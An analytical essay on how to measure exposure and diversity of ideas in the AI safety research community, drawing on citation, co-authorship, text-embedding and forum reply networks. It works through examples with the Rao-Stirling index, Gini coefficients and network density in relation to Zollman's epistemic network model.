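Researchers sometimes cite a work without building on it, although Rahkovsky and colleagues treat each citation as a statement that the researcher is building on someone else's work. Two of the most cited works in the futures cluster illustrate this. Toner and Acharya note that many AI researchers are sceptical of Kurzweil's book, so some of its citations are presumably critical. They also suspect that many papers cite the fourth work on the list, Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), only for a well-known observation that tasks people find hard are easy for computers and vice versa, which an author can repeat without having read the book.

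A critical citation is still good evidence of exposure to the cited work. A team that tries and fails to reproduce a result knows it better than most people who read the paper. But a citation cluster shouldn't be treated as a group of people who agree, because two camps that constantly attack each other's papers may well share a cluster while their beliefs remain as diverse as Zollman's argument requires.

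Even an author who means to use another paper's findings may get them wrong. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) says that Roytburg and Miller's study of AI safety and AI ethics examined "citation patterns" and found a high degree of "citation homophily". Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and deliberately did not analyze citations. *Whose Safety?* cites the same study and describes it correctly. Both papers have the same tie to the study in a citation network.

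A citation tie also runs one way, unlike the ties in Zollman's model. In the five-paper example, E's citation of D is evidence that E's authors saw D, but D's authors may never have heard of E. Since papers nearly always cite older work, evidence that two teams learn from each other usually requires several papers from each team.

Citations also arrive late, because a citation appears only after the citing researcher finishes and releases her own study. HKU's *Visibility Is Not Disruption* counted citations over five years from publication. Its data came from May 2026, so it could include papers only through 2021, which leaves out much of AI safety research. Even among the 2021 papers, only some had the full five years.

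Many references never become ties in a citation network because they can't be matched to an article. Rahkovsky and colleagues could match only about half of the non-Chinese references in a large Chinese database, and the rate for Web of Science was about 75%. Reference lists also omit work that an author read but decided not to cite.

### Citations or co-authorship

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller prefer co-authorship to citations because co-authorship shows full engagement with another person's research. They object that citation data are noisy, directional, and an imperfect signal of how readers received a work. These reasons are sensible if the question is whether two communities work together.

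The direction of citations is useful in an exposure network because exposure often runs only one way. Citations also help date exposure, since a citing paper's authors must have learned of the older work by the citing paper's publication date.

Citations also link a researcher to far more people than co-authorship does. A researcher who writes three papers in a year, each with five different co-authors, has 15 co-authorship ties from that year. If each paper has 40 references, she cites up to 120 papers, which may have several hundred authors in total. Researchers learn of most of the results they know by reading, so a co-authorship network omits most of their exposure to results. A citation network, however, includes many ties that involve little exposure. Co-authorship ties better capture exposure to unpublished results, because co-authors usually hear about the experiments that failed.

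One reader of *What holds AI safety together*, the Columbia students' co-authorship map, called citation analysis a "natural complement" to it. Such an analysis would help test the model only if it distinguished citations that use another team's results from those that only mention them. In *Science maps created exclusively with section-specific citations*, Bascur and Verberne built separate networks from the citations in introductions, methods, results and discussions. They wanted to bring out different topics, but the same division could help here because a citation in a results section is more likely to compare data. *How Does Research Evolve?* labels citations by type and links them to specific claims. Applied to papers that test rival solutions to the same safety problem, these methods could show how often each side takes the other's published results into account.

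## Measuring diversity of ideas from the texts

Zollman argues that a group with fewer ties will hold rival beliefs for longer. Testing this requires a measure of diversity that doesn't depend on the ties. If an analyst counted every isolated cluster of co-authors as a separate school of thought, sparse networks would look diverse by definition, even if all the clusters were pursuing the same idea. The texts of papers and forum posts could provide a measure independent of ties, because two people can write nearly the same paper or very different ones whether or not they know each other.

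### From texts to a diversity index

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar content. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose papers on reward learning get the vector (1, 0), papers on interpretability (0.8, 0.6) and papers on governance (0, 1). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position. For reward learning and interpretability, it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Distance is 1 minus the cosine, so these two topics are 0.2 apart. Interpretability and governance are 0.4 apart, and reward learning and governance are 1 apart.

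Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, distinguish three aspects of diversity: how many topics there are (variety), how evenly the papers are spread over them (balance), and how different the topics are (disparity). The Rao-Stirling index combines them:

D = sum over all pairs of different topics of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j. If each pair counts in both orders, D is the average distance between two papers drawn at random.

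| Reward learning | Interpretability | Governance | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |

The highest score belongs to a field with only two topics, because they are far apart.

Analysts often use k-means clustering to find topics. The analyst picks a number k, and the program places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. As with citation clusters, the number of clusters depends on the analyst's choice and not on whether the texts form groups, so it is a poor measure of diversity.

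Embeddings can also depend on citation ties. SPECTER, a popular embedding model for scientific papers, was trained to place papers close together if one cites the other. If two groups rarely cite each other, SPECTER may have learned to put their topics far apart, so comparing citation ties with SPECTER distances is partly circular.

Co-authorship causes a different problem when an analyst compares people by averaging the vectors of their papers. Suppose A has written a paper at (1, 0) and B one at (0, 1), so the cosine distance between them is 1. If they then write a joint paper at (0.7, 0.7), their averages become (0.85, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.85), and the distance falls to 0.3 although their separate work hasn't changed. Leaving out joint papers when comparing co-authors would avoid this.

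### Five clusters in 2022

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) introduced the dataset of forum posts and preprints mentioned earlier. They collected many kinds of text, including blogs and interview transcripts, but based their analysis on the two largest sources, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints from arXiv. They embedded each preprint's title and abstract with SPECTER. Forum posts often have no abstract, so for those they used the first two to five paragraphs.

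They then ran k-means with k = 5, which they chose by plotting how closely the clusters fit the texts for different values of k. They acknowledge that this choice is partly subjective. To name the clusters, they looked at who wrote the most in each one, then checked the names against the most common words.

| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Tends to appear on | Share by the five most prolific authors |
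|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv | Up to 29% |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Alignment Forum | Up to 45% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv | Up to 13% |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Alignment Forum | Up to 18% |
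| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | Alignment Forum | Up to 25% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the article counts Kirchner and colleagues give for each cluster's top five authors. They are upper limits, because an article by two of those authors counts twice. The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, 356 more than the number of articles in the analysis, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference.

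If people who write theory on the forum and people who run experiments for preprints rarely read each other, the field would have the kind of separation that is beneficial in Zollman's model. But some of the separation between clusters may come from the format of the texts. An abstract summarises a finished study in formal language, while the opening paragraphs of a post may be chatty or explain why the author is writing. An embedding model could place the two far apart even if they made the same argument. Kirchner and colleagues found no sharp boundary between forum posts and preprints in their map.

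They measured how concentrated authorship was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has written the same number of articles and approaches 1 if one person has written them all. If researcher i has written xᵢ articles and the n researchers have written an average of x̄ each, the coefficient is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs in both orders, divided by 2n²x̄. For four researchers with 1, 1, 1 and 9 articles, the average is 3, the sum is 6 × 8 = 48 and the coefficient is 48/96 = 0.5. Authorship was most concentrated in the foundations cluster, where Stuart Armstrong had 154 articles. He was also among the five most prolific authors in three of the other clusters.

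An index calculated over articles can differ greatly from one calculated over people. Suppose nine researchers write one paper each on one topic, a tenth writes nine on another, and the distance between the topics is 1. D is 0.5 if we count papers, because they are evenly divided, but only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if we count people, because they are divided nine to one. Zollman's model counts each agent once, and if the tenth researcher gives up, her approach disappears.

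Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their dataset was missing recent work because the number of preprints fell sharply after 2019. They trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment preprints from other preprints that these cite. Given one of each, it scored the alignment paper higher 75% of the time. They applied it to arXiv's AI section and added 4,621 papers to the published dataset. This reduced the share of forum posts from 75% to about 29% of forum posts and preprints combined. They report that the clusters remained in distinct regions of the map, but a diversity index for the enlarged set would mostly describe papers that an imperfect classifier had selected.

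The field has since changed too much for the five clusters to describe it. Kirchner and colleagues gave language models as the typical example of a tool rather than an agent, but safety researchers now also study language models that act as agents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's more recent list of safety-specific topics includes sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find interpretable concepts inside a model, and monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The papers they cite for these topics date from 2023 and 2025.

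### Are safety and ethics papers becoming more alike?

In a 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences since 2018. The safety papers, which include preprints, come from their earlier review, 35 organisations and various individual researchers. This method brought in some general machine learning research, such as *Consistency Models*, which presents a fast way to generate images.

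For each year, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh calculated the average cosine similarity between every safety paper and every ethics paper. This similarity has risen over time. The change seems to come from the safety side, since safety papers have moved further towards the average ethics paper than ethics papers have towards the average safety paper. They say the fields may be converging, but that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, could also be responsible.

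The average similarity between the two fields can also rise without the fields converging, if each becomes narrower. Suppose half the papers in each field are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). A safety paper and an ethics paper then share a topic half the time, so the average similarity is 0.5. If every paper in both fields moves to (1, 0), the average similarity rises to 1, even though the fields had the same mix of topics as each other both before and after. If both fields now write more about language models, the measured similarity would rise even if neither reads the other's work. Calculating the average similarity within each field as well would help to separate narrowing from convergence.

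### What "disengagement" measures

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. They left out 19 papers because they couldn't get the full text.

The engagement scale measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it only mentions or cites it in passing, 3 if such a discussion is a major thread, and 4 if it is the central topic. The integration scale measures how far a paper connects the concerns of both fields. A paper scores 1 if it works entirely within one field's view or treats the other only as an opponent, 2 if it includes topics or techniques from both without really connecting them, 3 if it argues that the concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint framework. On each scale, 1 and 2 count as low and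 3 and 4 as high, so combining the two scales gives four "engagement modes".

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

To check the scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, the 172 that the model had first placed outside disengagement and 100 chosen at random from the rest. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its explanation and changed their own score if it convinced them. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62. They describe this as independent verification, but the higher values partly reflect how persuasive the model's explanations were. The lower values are better evidence of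 how well two independent readers would agree.

The check covered 100 random papers, about 3% of those the model first called disengaged. Even if it had found no mistakes, up to about 3% of that whole group could still be misclassified, at the 95% confidence level. That would be about 100 papers, which is large compared with the 163 in the other three modes. Disengagement would still be above 92%, so this sampling error hardly affects the main result, but the sizes of the small groups are much less certain.

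Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the substance of the tensions between the fields. A low score can't show refusal, or even ignorance of the other field. Around 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field, and most of these still count as disengaged, so more than a quarter of disengaged papers mention the other field.

Many of the disengaged papers are on subjects that give no reason to discuss the other field's positions. About 20% of them deal with robustness and resistance to attacks, which none of the bridging or confrontation papers address. Someone who develops a method for filtering noisy data may know the ethics literature well and still not bring it up. The study doesn't compare these two fields with other pairs, so it's unclear whether 95.4% is unusual. Perhaps 95% of papers on computer vision also don't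 discuss the positions of people who work on speech recognition.

The scale has a more serious problem for an exposure network. Under the instructions to the model, using the other field's concepts or methods doesn't count as engagement. In the example they give, an ethics paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's judgments, gets an engagement score of 1 unless it discusses safety researchers' positions. Yet someone who writes such a paper has probably read a good deal of safety research and may use its results. Disengaged ethics papers take 17% of their risk and solution categories from the safety list, and disengaged safety papers take 28% from the ethics list. Some of this overlap may come from reading the other field's work, and some from working on the same problems independently.

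The scale also rates papers, not people. Someone who writes a technical paper for a safety audience and a fairness paper for an ethics conference knows both fields, but both papers may score 1. Using co-authorship data, Roytburg and Miller labelled about half of the authors with two or more papers as mixed, which suggests that this could be common. The 95.4% is good evidence that papers rarely debate the other field's positions, but weak evidence about what their authors have read.

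### Narrowing in AI research at large

Klinger and colleagues studied whether AI research as a whole was becoming less diverse. The first version of their paper appeared in 2020, and their data end in August of that year, before most of the research on large language models. They identified topics with an algorithm that groups words by how often they occur in the same abstracts, and kept 557 after removing topics that were too general or hard to interpret. They then calculated three kinds of diversity measure, including the Rao-Stirling index, in three versions each.

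Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017 on the Rao-Stirling index and the measures of balance. This stagnation was the main result, though diversity declined in some of the additional tests. In random samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on all nine measures. But when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and accounted for how much each one published, the difference between companies and other organisations was statistically significant at the 5% level on only two of the nine. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, also seemed to cover a narrow range, although these estimates were very uncertain.

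Klinger and colleagues worry that researchers might settle too early on deep learning, the approach behind most current AI systems. Stagnating diversity is consistent with that worry, but diversity could also stagnate because researchers had compared the alternatives and chosen the best one. Even a community with transient diversity eventually converges. The index can show when a field narrows, but not whether researchers were right to drop the ideas they did.

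A newer concern is that researchers may get their ideas from the same AI systems. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) tested this with 219,655 research ideas from combinations of five agent frameworks (programs that guide a language model through developing an idea) and five language models. For each idea, the system received five related papers and an instruction to propose something new. Most frameworks could also search for more papers. The study measured breadth as the average cosine distance between ideas in the same research area, which is the Rao-Stirling index with every idea treated as its own topic.

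The AI-generated ideas had an average breadth of 0.554, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers in the same areas. They were also closer to the five papers they started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question absent from the starting papers, but 90.4% had a new method.

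Part of the gap may come from the design of the test. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to lie between them, and averages are less spread out than the things they average. A human paper needed to cite only one of the five to count as a follow-up, so it could easily be about something else. A fairer comparison would give people the same five papers and the same instruction.

However, using several language models did not restore the breadth of human research. Ideas from different models were on average 0.570 apart, still closer together than human papers. If this also holds in practice, two researchers with no ties could end up with similar ideas because they use similar AI systems, and a sparse network would not keep their ideas diverse. The study covers 155 research areas, but AI safety isn't among the computer science areas it lists. It also tested mostly small models, with 8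 to 35 billion parameters, although the larger GPT-5.4 had the widest gap in breadth.

### Sharing a topic and sharing a belief

All these indices measure what people write about, while Zollman's model is about which method they think is better. A crude embedding that records only which words occur illustrates the difference. The following three sentences are an example, with "make" and "makes" counted as one word.

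- Human feedback makes language models honest.
- Human feedback does not make language models honest.
- Treaties make AI developers cautious.

The first sentence has six different words and the second has eight, including all six from the first. Their cosine similarity is 6/√(6 × 8) = 0.87, so they are only 0.13 apart although they contradict each other. The first and third share one word and are 0.82 apart, but the same person could easily believe both. Modern embedding models capture meaning much better than counts of shared words do, but they still mainly group texts by subject. Kirchner and colleagues warn that similar texts in a cluster need not share a method or a research agenda.

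Two groups can write about the same topic and disagree completely. Other groups may cover different topics because they agree and have divided the work. If everyone in a field believed that interpretability and governance were both necessary and half worked on each, an index of topic diversity could be high even though nobody disagreed.

For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that nearly the same share of bridging papers (44.07%) and confrontation papers (43.75%) discuss how to think about catastrophic risks, although bridging papers look for common ground and confrontation papers reject the opposing field's view. For 14 of the 15 themes they identified, coverage did not differ significantly among the three modes other than disengagement.

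They also tried to record beliefs directly. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 163 papers in those three modes and classified whether each one endorsed, qualified, contested or only described a risk or a proposed solution. Of the 1,254 judgments, 70.89% were "endorses" and 17 (1.36%) were "contests". This doesn't fit well with the earlier scoring, because even if all 17 came from different confrontation papers, 15 of the 32 papers in that group would contest nothing. The model may have recorded many criticisms as qualifications, or one of the two classifications may be unreliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check these judgments against an independent reading.

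The approach could still work on a better sample. An analyst could collect papers about one safety problem with two rival solutions, record which solution each researcher favours, and calculate the chance that two randomly chosen researchers disagree. If a share p favours one solution, that chance is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.18 for a nine-to-one split. Repeating this every year would show whether disagreement lasted longer where researchers had fewer ties to each other beforehand.

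In Zollman's model, an agent's choice of topic shows which method they think is better, because agents always work on that method. Of the four medical researchers in his example, two test the new treatment at first and none do after the meeting. If the distance between the treatments were set to 1, a topic index would fall from 0.5 to 0. The index would not show that one researcher still gives the new treatment a probability of 0.46 and would be much easier to persuade to test it than another, who gives it only 0.18. Real researchers also choose topics because of their skills, their funding or what their colleagues are already doing, and some keep publishing on an approach after they have stopped believing in it.

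## Forum posts, replies and links

Posts on the Alignment Forum usually have one author or a small team, so a co-authorship network built from them would have few ties. Users interact mostly in the comments, where anyone can see who replied to whom and when. Comments may also mention failed attempts that never appear in a paper.

Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger forum that covers rationality, philosophy and forecasting as well as AI. Only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum, but anybody with an account can comment on LessWrong. Some AI safety discussion takes place on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *EA EDA* (2024), an analysis of the forum's activity in 2023, found that AI safety was the most common topic of posts.

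### What the forums make public

Eevee (2021) asked in *Database dumps of the EA Forum* for a copy of the forum's content, and a staff member replied that people could download it through an existing interface. LessWrong has a similar interface. A crawl of LessWrong from May 2026 contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, the oldest from the mid-2000s. For each comment, the crawl includes the text, author, time, score, number of votes and the comment it replies to, which is enough to rebuild nearly every thread.

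The crawl leaves out shortform, the brief notes that users publish without writing a full post. Its fields include no topic tags or Alignment Forum marker, so an analyst would have to identify the AI safety posts some other way, which brings back the boundary problem.

Comments on LessWrong are spread very unevenly across posts and commenters. The median post has four comments and 26% of posts have none, while one thread has 2,001. The five most prolific of the 22,139 commenters wrote 58,172 comments, or 6.4% of the total.

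A companion crawl of the EA Forum, *eaforum 260506*, has similar fields. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which continues the collection that Kirchner and colleagues described, has 14,271 documents from forums, blogs, preprints and other sources. It includes the number of comments on each post but not the comments themselves, so nobody can build a reply network from it.

None of these datasets shows who read a post or who voted on it. The EA Forum's moderators can find out who voted, but they promise to look only in cases such as suspected fake accounts, mass downvoting or severe safety concerns. In *eaforum 260506*, the highest score is 715 but no post has more than 313 votes, so some votes must count for more than one point, and a post's score is not a count of its voters.

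### Four networks from one thread

Suppose A publishes a post. B, C and D each reply to A, A replies to B, and E replies to D. In the simplest network, two people are tied if either has replied to the other. The ties are A–B, A–C, A–D and D–E, four of the ten possible, so the density is 0.4. If the ties have directions, there are five: B to A, C to A, D to A, A to B and E to D. Only A and B have replied to each other, so the reciprocity, or share of directed ties that are returned, is two in five (40%).

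Replies, like citations, point in the opposite direction to the flow of evidence. *Differences in structure and dynamics of networks* (2019), a study of web forums, draws its arrows from the original poster to the replier, which suits an exposure network better.

That study also describes a second network, in which two people have a tie if they commented in the same thread, and the tie gets stronger with each thread they share. All five people here commented in the same thread, so the density is 1.

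Links between posts form a third network. If D's comment links to an old post by F, D is tied to F even though F never took part in the thread. Such links resemble citations and have the same weaknesses, including self-citation. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* ranked LessWrong posts by the number of links they had received from elsewhere on the site. "AGI Ruin", Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, ranked first for 2022 with 158 links. A later version of the spreadsheet separates authors' links to their own work. These made up only 2 of the 159 links it counts for "AGI Ruin", but 17 of 63 for another popular post, "Reward is not the optimization target".

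The fourth network would link voters to the authors they vote for, but only the forums' staff have the data to build it. Votes could reveal beliefs as well as attention. LessWrong lets users vote on whether they agree with a comment, and one user suggested using these votes to find "thought groups", which would consist of people who agree, not just people who write about the same topic.

The exposure network, which records who read whom, differs from both the reply network and the participation network. Suppose the comments in the example arrived in the order given. Suppose also that everyone read everything already posted before commenting, and didn't return after their last comment. B has read A; C has read A and B; D has read A, B and C; A has read B, C and D; and E has read all four others. That makes 13 of 20 possible directed ties, a density of 0.65. The reply network includes only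 5 of these 13, while the participation network would wrongly imply that B read E.

| Network | Pairs with a tie, out of 10 | Directed ties, out of 20 | Directed ties returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 4 | 5 | 2 (40%) |
| Shared participation | 10 | No direction | No direction |
| Exposure, if everyone reads what is already there | 10 | 13 | 6 (46%) |

### What analysts have measured

No published study seems to report the density or reciprocity of replies on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. *EA EDA* listed network analysis as future work, to look for "schools of thought" among users.

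The public figures for LessWrong allow a rough upper limit on the density of ties between commenters. The 22,139 commenters form about 245 million pairs, so even if each of the 906,338 comments had created a new tie, the density would be below 0.004. But the count includes everyone who commented on any subject over two decades, and many of them were never active at the same time. A useful figure would have to cover a single year and a single topic.

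The closest thing to a network study is an informal one that Matt Brooks did during a fellowship at the Future of Life Foundation. He collected the EA Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 and linked each commenter to the post's author. He then calculated PageRank, which scores authors highly if many people comment on their posts, especially people whose own posts attract many comments. Toby Tremlett, whose job is to look after the forum's content, ranked first. Vasco Grilo, who often writes about animal welfare, scored 8.9 times as high as the author in 37th place.

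So the people at the centre of the EA Forum aren't necessarily AI safety researchers. The way Brooks draws ties also loses information. In the example thread, E's reply to D would become a tie from E to A, and A's answer to B would disappear, because A can't have a tie to herself. The density would still be 0.4, but reciprocity would fall from 40% to zero.

A fuller analysis exists for Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied its first twelve days, with 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments. The median account was active for less than three minutes, so the results don't show how alignment researchers behave, but anyone could apply the method to LessWrong.

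Price and colleagues built two networks of forum accounts. The first ties two accounts if both posted in the same section. Most accounts had posted in the general section, so the 10,191 accounts had about 32 million ties, a density of 0.62. To keep large sections from dominating small ones, they weighted the ties by Newman's rule, treating each section as a paper and the accounts that posted in it as its authors. In the second network, a tie runs from a commenter to the author of the post. It has 14,067 accounts and 108,512 tied pairs, a density of 0.001. For the same forum, two reasonable definitions of a tie therefore give densities that differ by a factor of more than 500.

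They also looked for communities with an algorithm similar to Leiden. Ties between communities made up 35% of the participation network, even after they kept only the strongest tenth of its ties, and 70% of the comment network. A researcher could therefore make a forum look like a set of isolated groups, or the opposite, by choosing which of the two networks to report.

Reciprocity in the comment network was only 1%, which Price and colleagues interpret as a sign that accounts broadcast more than they converse. But Moltbook's interface provided only comments made directly on a post, and at most 100 per post. Because replies to comments were missing, an account that answered everyone who commented on its posts would have returned a tie only if it had also commented on one of the other account's posts. LessWrong's data include replies to comments, so a study of that forum could avoid this problem.

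A reciprocity of, say, 30% on LessWrong would mean little without a comparison. Other studies of Moltbook make two kinds of comparison. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compares the network with a null model in which ties are rewired, and finds that the real network is more modular. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit by counting the 13 patterns that ties among three users can form. Most of the patterns, including those with returned ties, were more common on Reddit. Reddit would be a sensible comparison for LessWrong too.

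However, a lively network of replies may contain little evidence. In *Multi-layer network analysis of deliberation in an online discussion platform*, Gao, Ye and Ackland (2024) measured deliberation in 72 Reddit communities using only the structure of the threads and who replied to whom. Communities devoted to sports and to particular regions scored highest. Because these measures don't include the content of posts, an argument about football could score higher than a discussion between two researchers comparing experimental results.

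A reply network built from the whole EA Forum would have a similar problem, because it would partly record who argued about the forum's scandals. A former staff member writes in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that drama drives the most engagement and produces the worst comment sections. *EA EDA* found that AI safety ranked first by number of posts in 2023 but third by number of comments, behind two topics about the movement itself.

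### A post that everyone can read

Exposure is hard to infer from replies, mainly because anyone can read a public post and most readers leave no trace. Sarah, a member of the team that runs the EA Forum, reports that about 4,500 people used the forum while logged in during an average month, and 13,700 over a year, not counting people who read without logging in. *Will Aldred's Shortform*, a note by one of the forum's moderators, refers to a "silent majority" of users who vote but do little else.

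The number of votes gives a minimum for this hidden audience. If A's post in the example has 40 votes and only five people wrote anything in the thread, at least 35 others saw the post but have no tie to A in the reply network. The audience also includes people who read the post without voting. The exposure network could easily be ten times as dense as the reply network, and the factor could be far higher for a well-known post.

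People on the forum see only some of the posts, because they can't read them all and tend to read the same authors. If 100 researchers each publish one post and have time to read only ten of the others, the network's density is about 0.1, compared with 1 for a complete network, in which everyone reads everything.

The density of 0.1 can also describe very different networks. If the researchers choose their ten posts at random, each result reaches about ten people, and a misleading one can put off only those ten. If nearly everyone reads the same ten famous authors, a misleading result from any of them reaches nearly the whole group at once, while most of the other 90 researchers have no readers. This is the "royal family" that Bala and Goyal worried about. The true network is denser than the replies suggest because some readers never comment, but sparser than one would expect from public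 posts because some authors take up most of the attention. I know of no public data that show which error is larger, so a reply network can't be corrected by a simple factor.

Researchers can at least measure how concentrated attention is on a forum. Price and colleagues found that upvotes on Moltbook were more concentrated than posts, with Gini coefficients of 0.99 for the upvotes an account received and 0.60 for the number of posts it wrote. LessWrong publishes the scores and vote counts needed for the same comparison.

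Better data exist but are private. Every year the EA Forum sends its users a personal summary, and *Your 2025 EA Forum Wrapped* shows the time they spent on the site and the posts they read most. The forum's staff must therefore have reading records for individual users, which come closer to an exposure network than any other data discussed so far. The staff could count how many AI safety researchers on a given list opened each post, without publishing any names. The count would miss anyone who read the post elsewhere, and someone who opens a post may not take in its results.

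### Who stays away

Forum data also omits researchers who don't use the forums. The best evidence about them is a LessWrong discussion from about 2019. The person who started it had just attended a retreat with many alignment researchers and had found that the vast majority rarely or never posted or commented. The poster hadn't had time to ask them why, so the discussion began with guesses, and other users added their own reasons.

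Several people found it quicker to talk in person than to comment on the forum. One researcher moved a disagreement from the comments to private messages and estimated that the two sides understood each other about five times faster there. The researcher later posted a summary, so the forum has the conclusion but not most of the exchange. Others worried that a hasty comment would make them look bad, or felt obliged to answer criticism they didn't find useful.

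The same researcher gave another reason that matters more for a study of rival ideas. Most people on the two forums seemed to share assumptions about AI safety, roughly those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the researcher didn't hold. The posts, votes and replies all reflected them. The researcher talked to people with a more similar outlook, many of them at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but not on the forums.

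If researchers with minority views are the most likely to stay off forums, the forums will look more uniform than the field. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers favour one approach and 40 favour another. The chance that two researchers chosen at random disagree is about 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If half of the first group but only a tenth of the second use a forum, it has 30 users from the first group and 4 from the second. The chance that two of its users disagree is then about 2 × (30/34) × (4/34) = 0.21. An analyst with only forum data would wrongly conclude that the field had lost most of its diversity.

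Researchers who don't post on the forums may still read them. The person who had been to the retreat added that many of the researchers there knew the forums and read at least some of the posts. Those researchers see other people's results on the forums but don't post their own, so their ties in the exposure network run one way.

This is weak evidence. It consists of one person's impression of one retreat and the comments of a few people who, unlike the researchers in question, were willing to write on LessWrong. Nobody counted how many researchers shared each reason, and both the field and the forums have changed a lot since. *EA EDA* similarly remarks that some influential people in effective altruism hardly post on the EA Forum, though they might read it, but this too is a personal impression.

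Comparing the names on AI safety papers with the forums' user lists would give a firmer answer about how much the two groups overlap, but many users write under pseudonyms. The analyst behind *EA EDA* wrote code to find users who behaved alike, but withheld the results after noticing that they also showed which accounts most resembled the anonymous ones. A survey would avoid that problem by asking a sample of published researchers which forums they read, how often they comment, and whose results they have learned about there.

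## Putting a measured network into an epistemic model

Zollman's model requires three inputs: how many of each agent's trials every other agent takes into account, how hard the two methods are to tell apart, and what each agent believes at the start. A network measured from publication and forum data supplies part of the first input and very little of the other two. The analyst has to choose the rest, and those choices can affect the results more than the data do.

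### Three networks for one community

Suppose 100 safety researchers work in five labs of 20, and each sees the results of everyone else in their lab. All 100 also post their results on one public forum and read everything there. If a tie means belonging to the same lab, each lab has 190 ties and the community has 950 of 4,950 possible ties, a density of 0.19. If a tie means reading someone's results, the density is 1. The same researchers therefore form a rather sparse network under the first definition and the complete network under the second, which was the least reliable of the three networks Zollman compared.

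Density also leaves out how the ties are arranged. If the 100 people are placed in a circle and each is tied to the nine nearest people on either side and to the person directly opposite, everyone has 19 ties, as in the labs. The density is again 0.19, but this lattice has no separate groups.

| | Five labs | Lattice | One forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 950 | 950 | 4,950 |
| Density | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
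| Clustering coefficient | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Components | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Most batches of data one person can see in a round | 20 | 20 | 100 |

In a lab, all 20 people see the same 20 batches, so a misleading set of results simultaneously reaches everyone who is wavering. Adjacent people in the lattice share 18 of their 20 batches, people ten places apart share nine, and people 25 places apart share none. The labs can also settle permanently on different methods. Bala and Goyal's theorem rules this out for the lattice if one method is better.

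Density is even less useful for comparing groups of different sizes. A ring of 1,815 people, the number of authors on the Columbia students' map, has a density of 0.001. At a density of 0.19, each of them would have about 345 neighbours. A network of ten people with a density of 0.19 couldn't link everyone, because that takes at least nine of the 45 possible ties, a density of 0.2. The average number of neighbours, compared with a ring and a complete network of the same size, is a better guide to what the model will do.

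### How much evidence a tie carries

In the original model, a tie passes on a whole batch of results or nothing. Measured ties have weights, and the analyst has to turn these into amounts of evidence. The update rule in Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, is a convenient starting point. If a batch of n trials of the new method has k successes, the rule amounts to

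new odds = old odds × r^(2k − n), where r = (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε).

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures, and the exponents of several batches add together. The analyst can make a colleague's evidence count for less by multiplying its exponent by a weight between 0 and 1.

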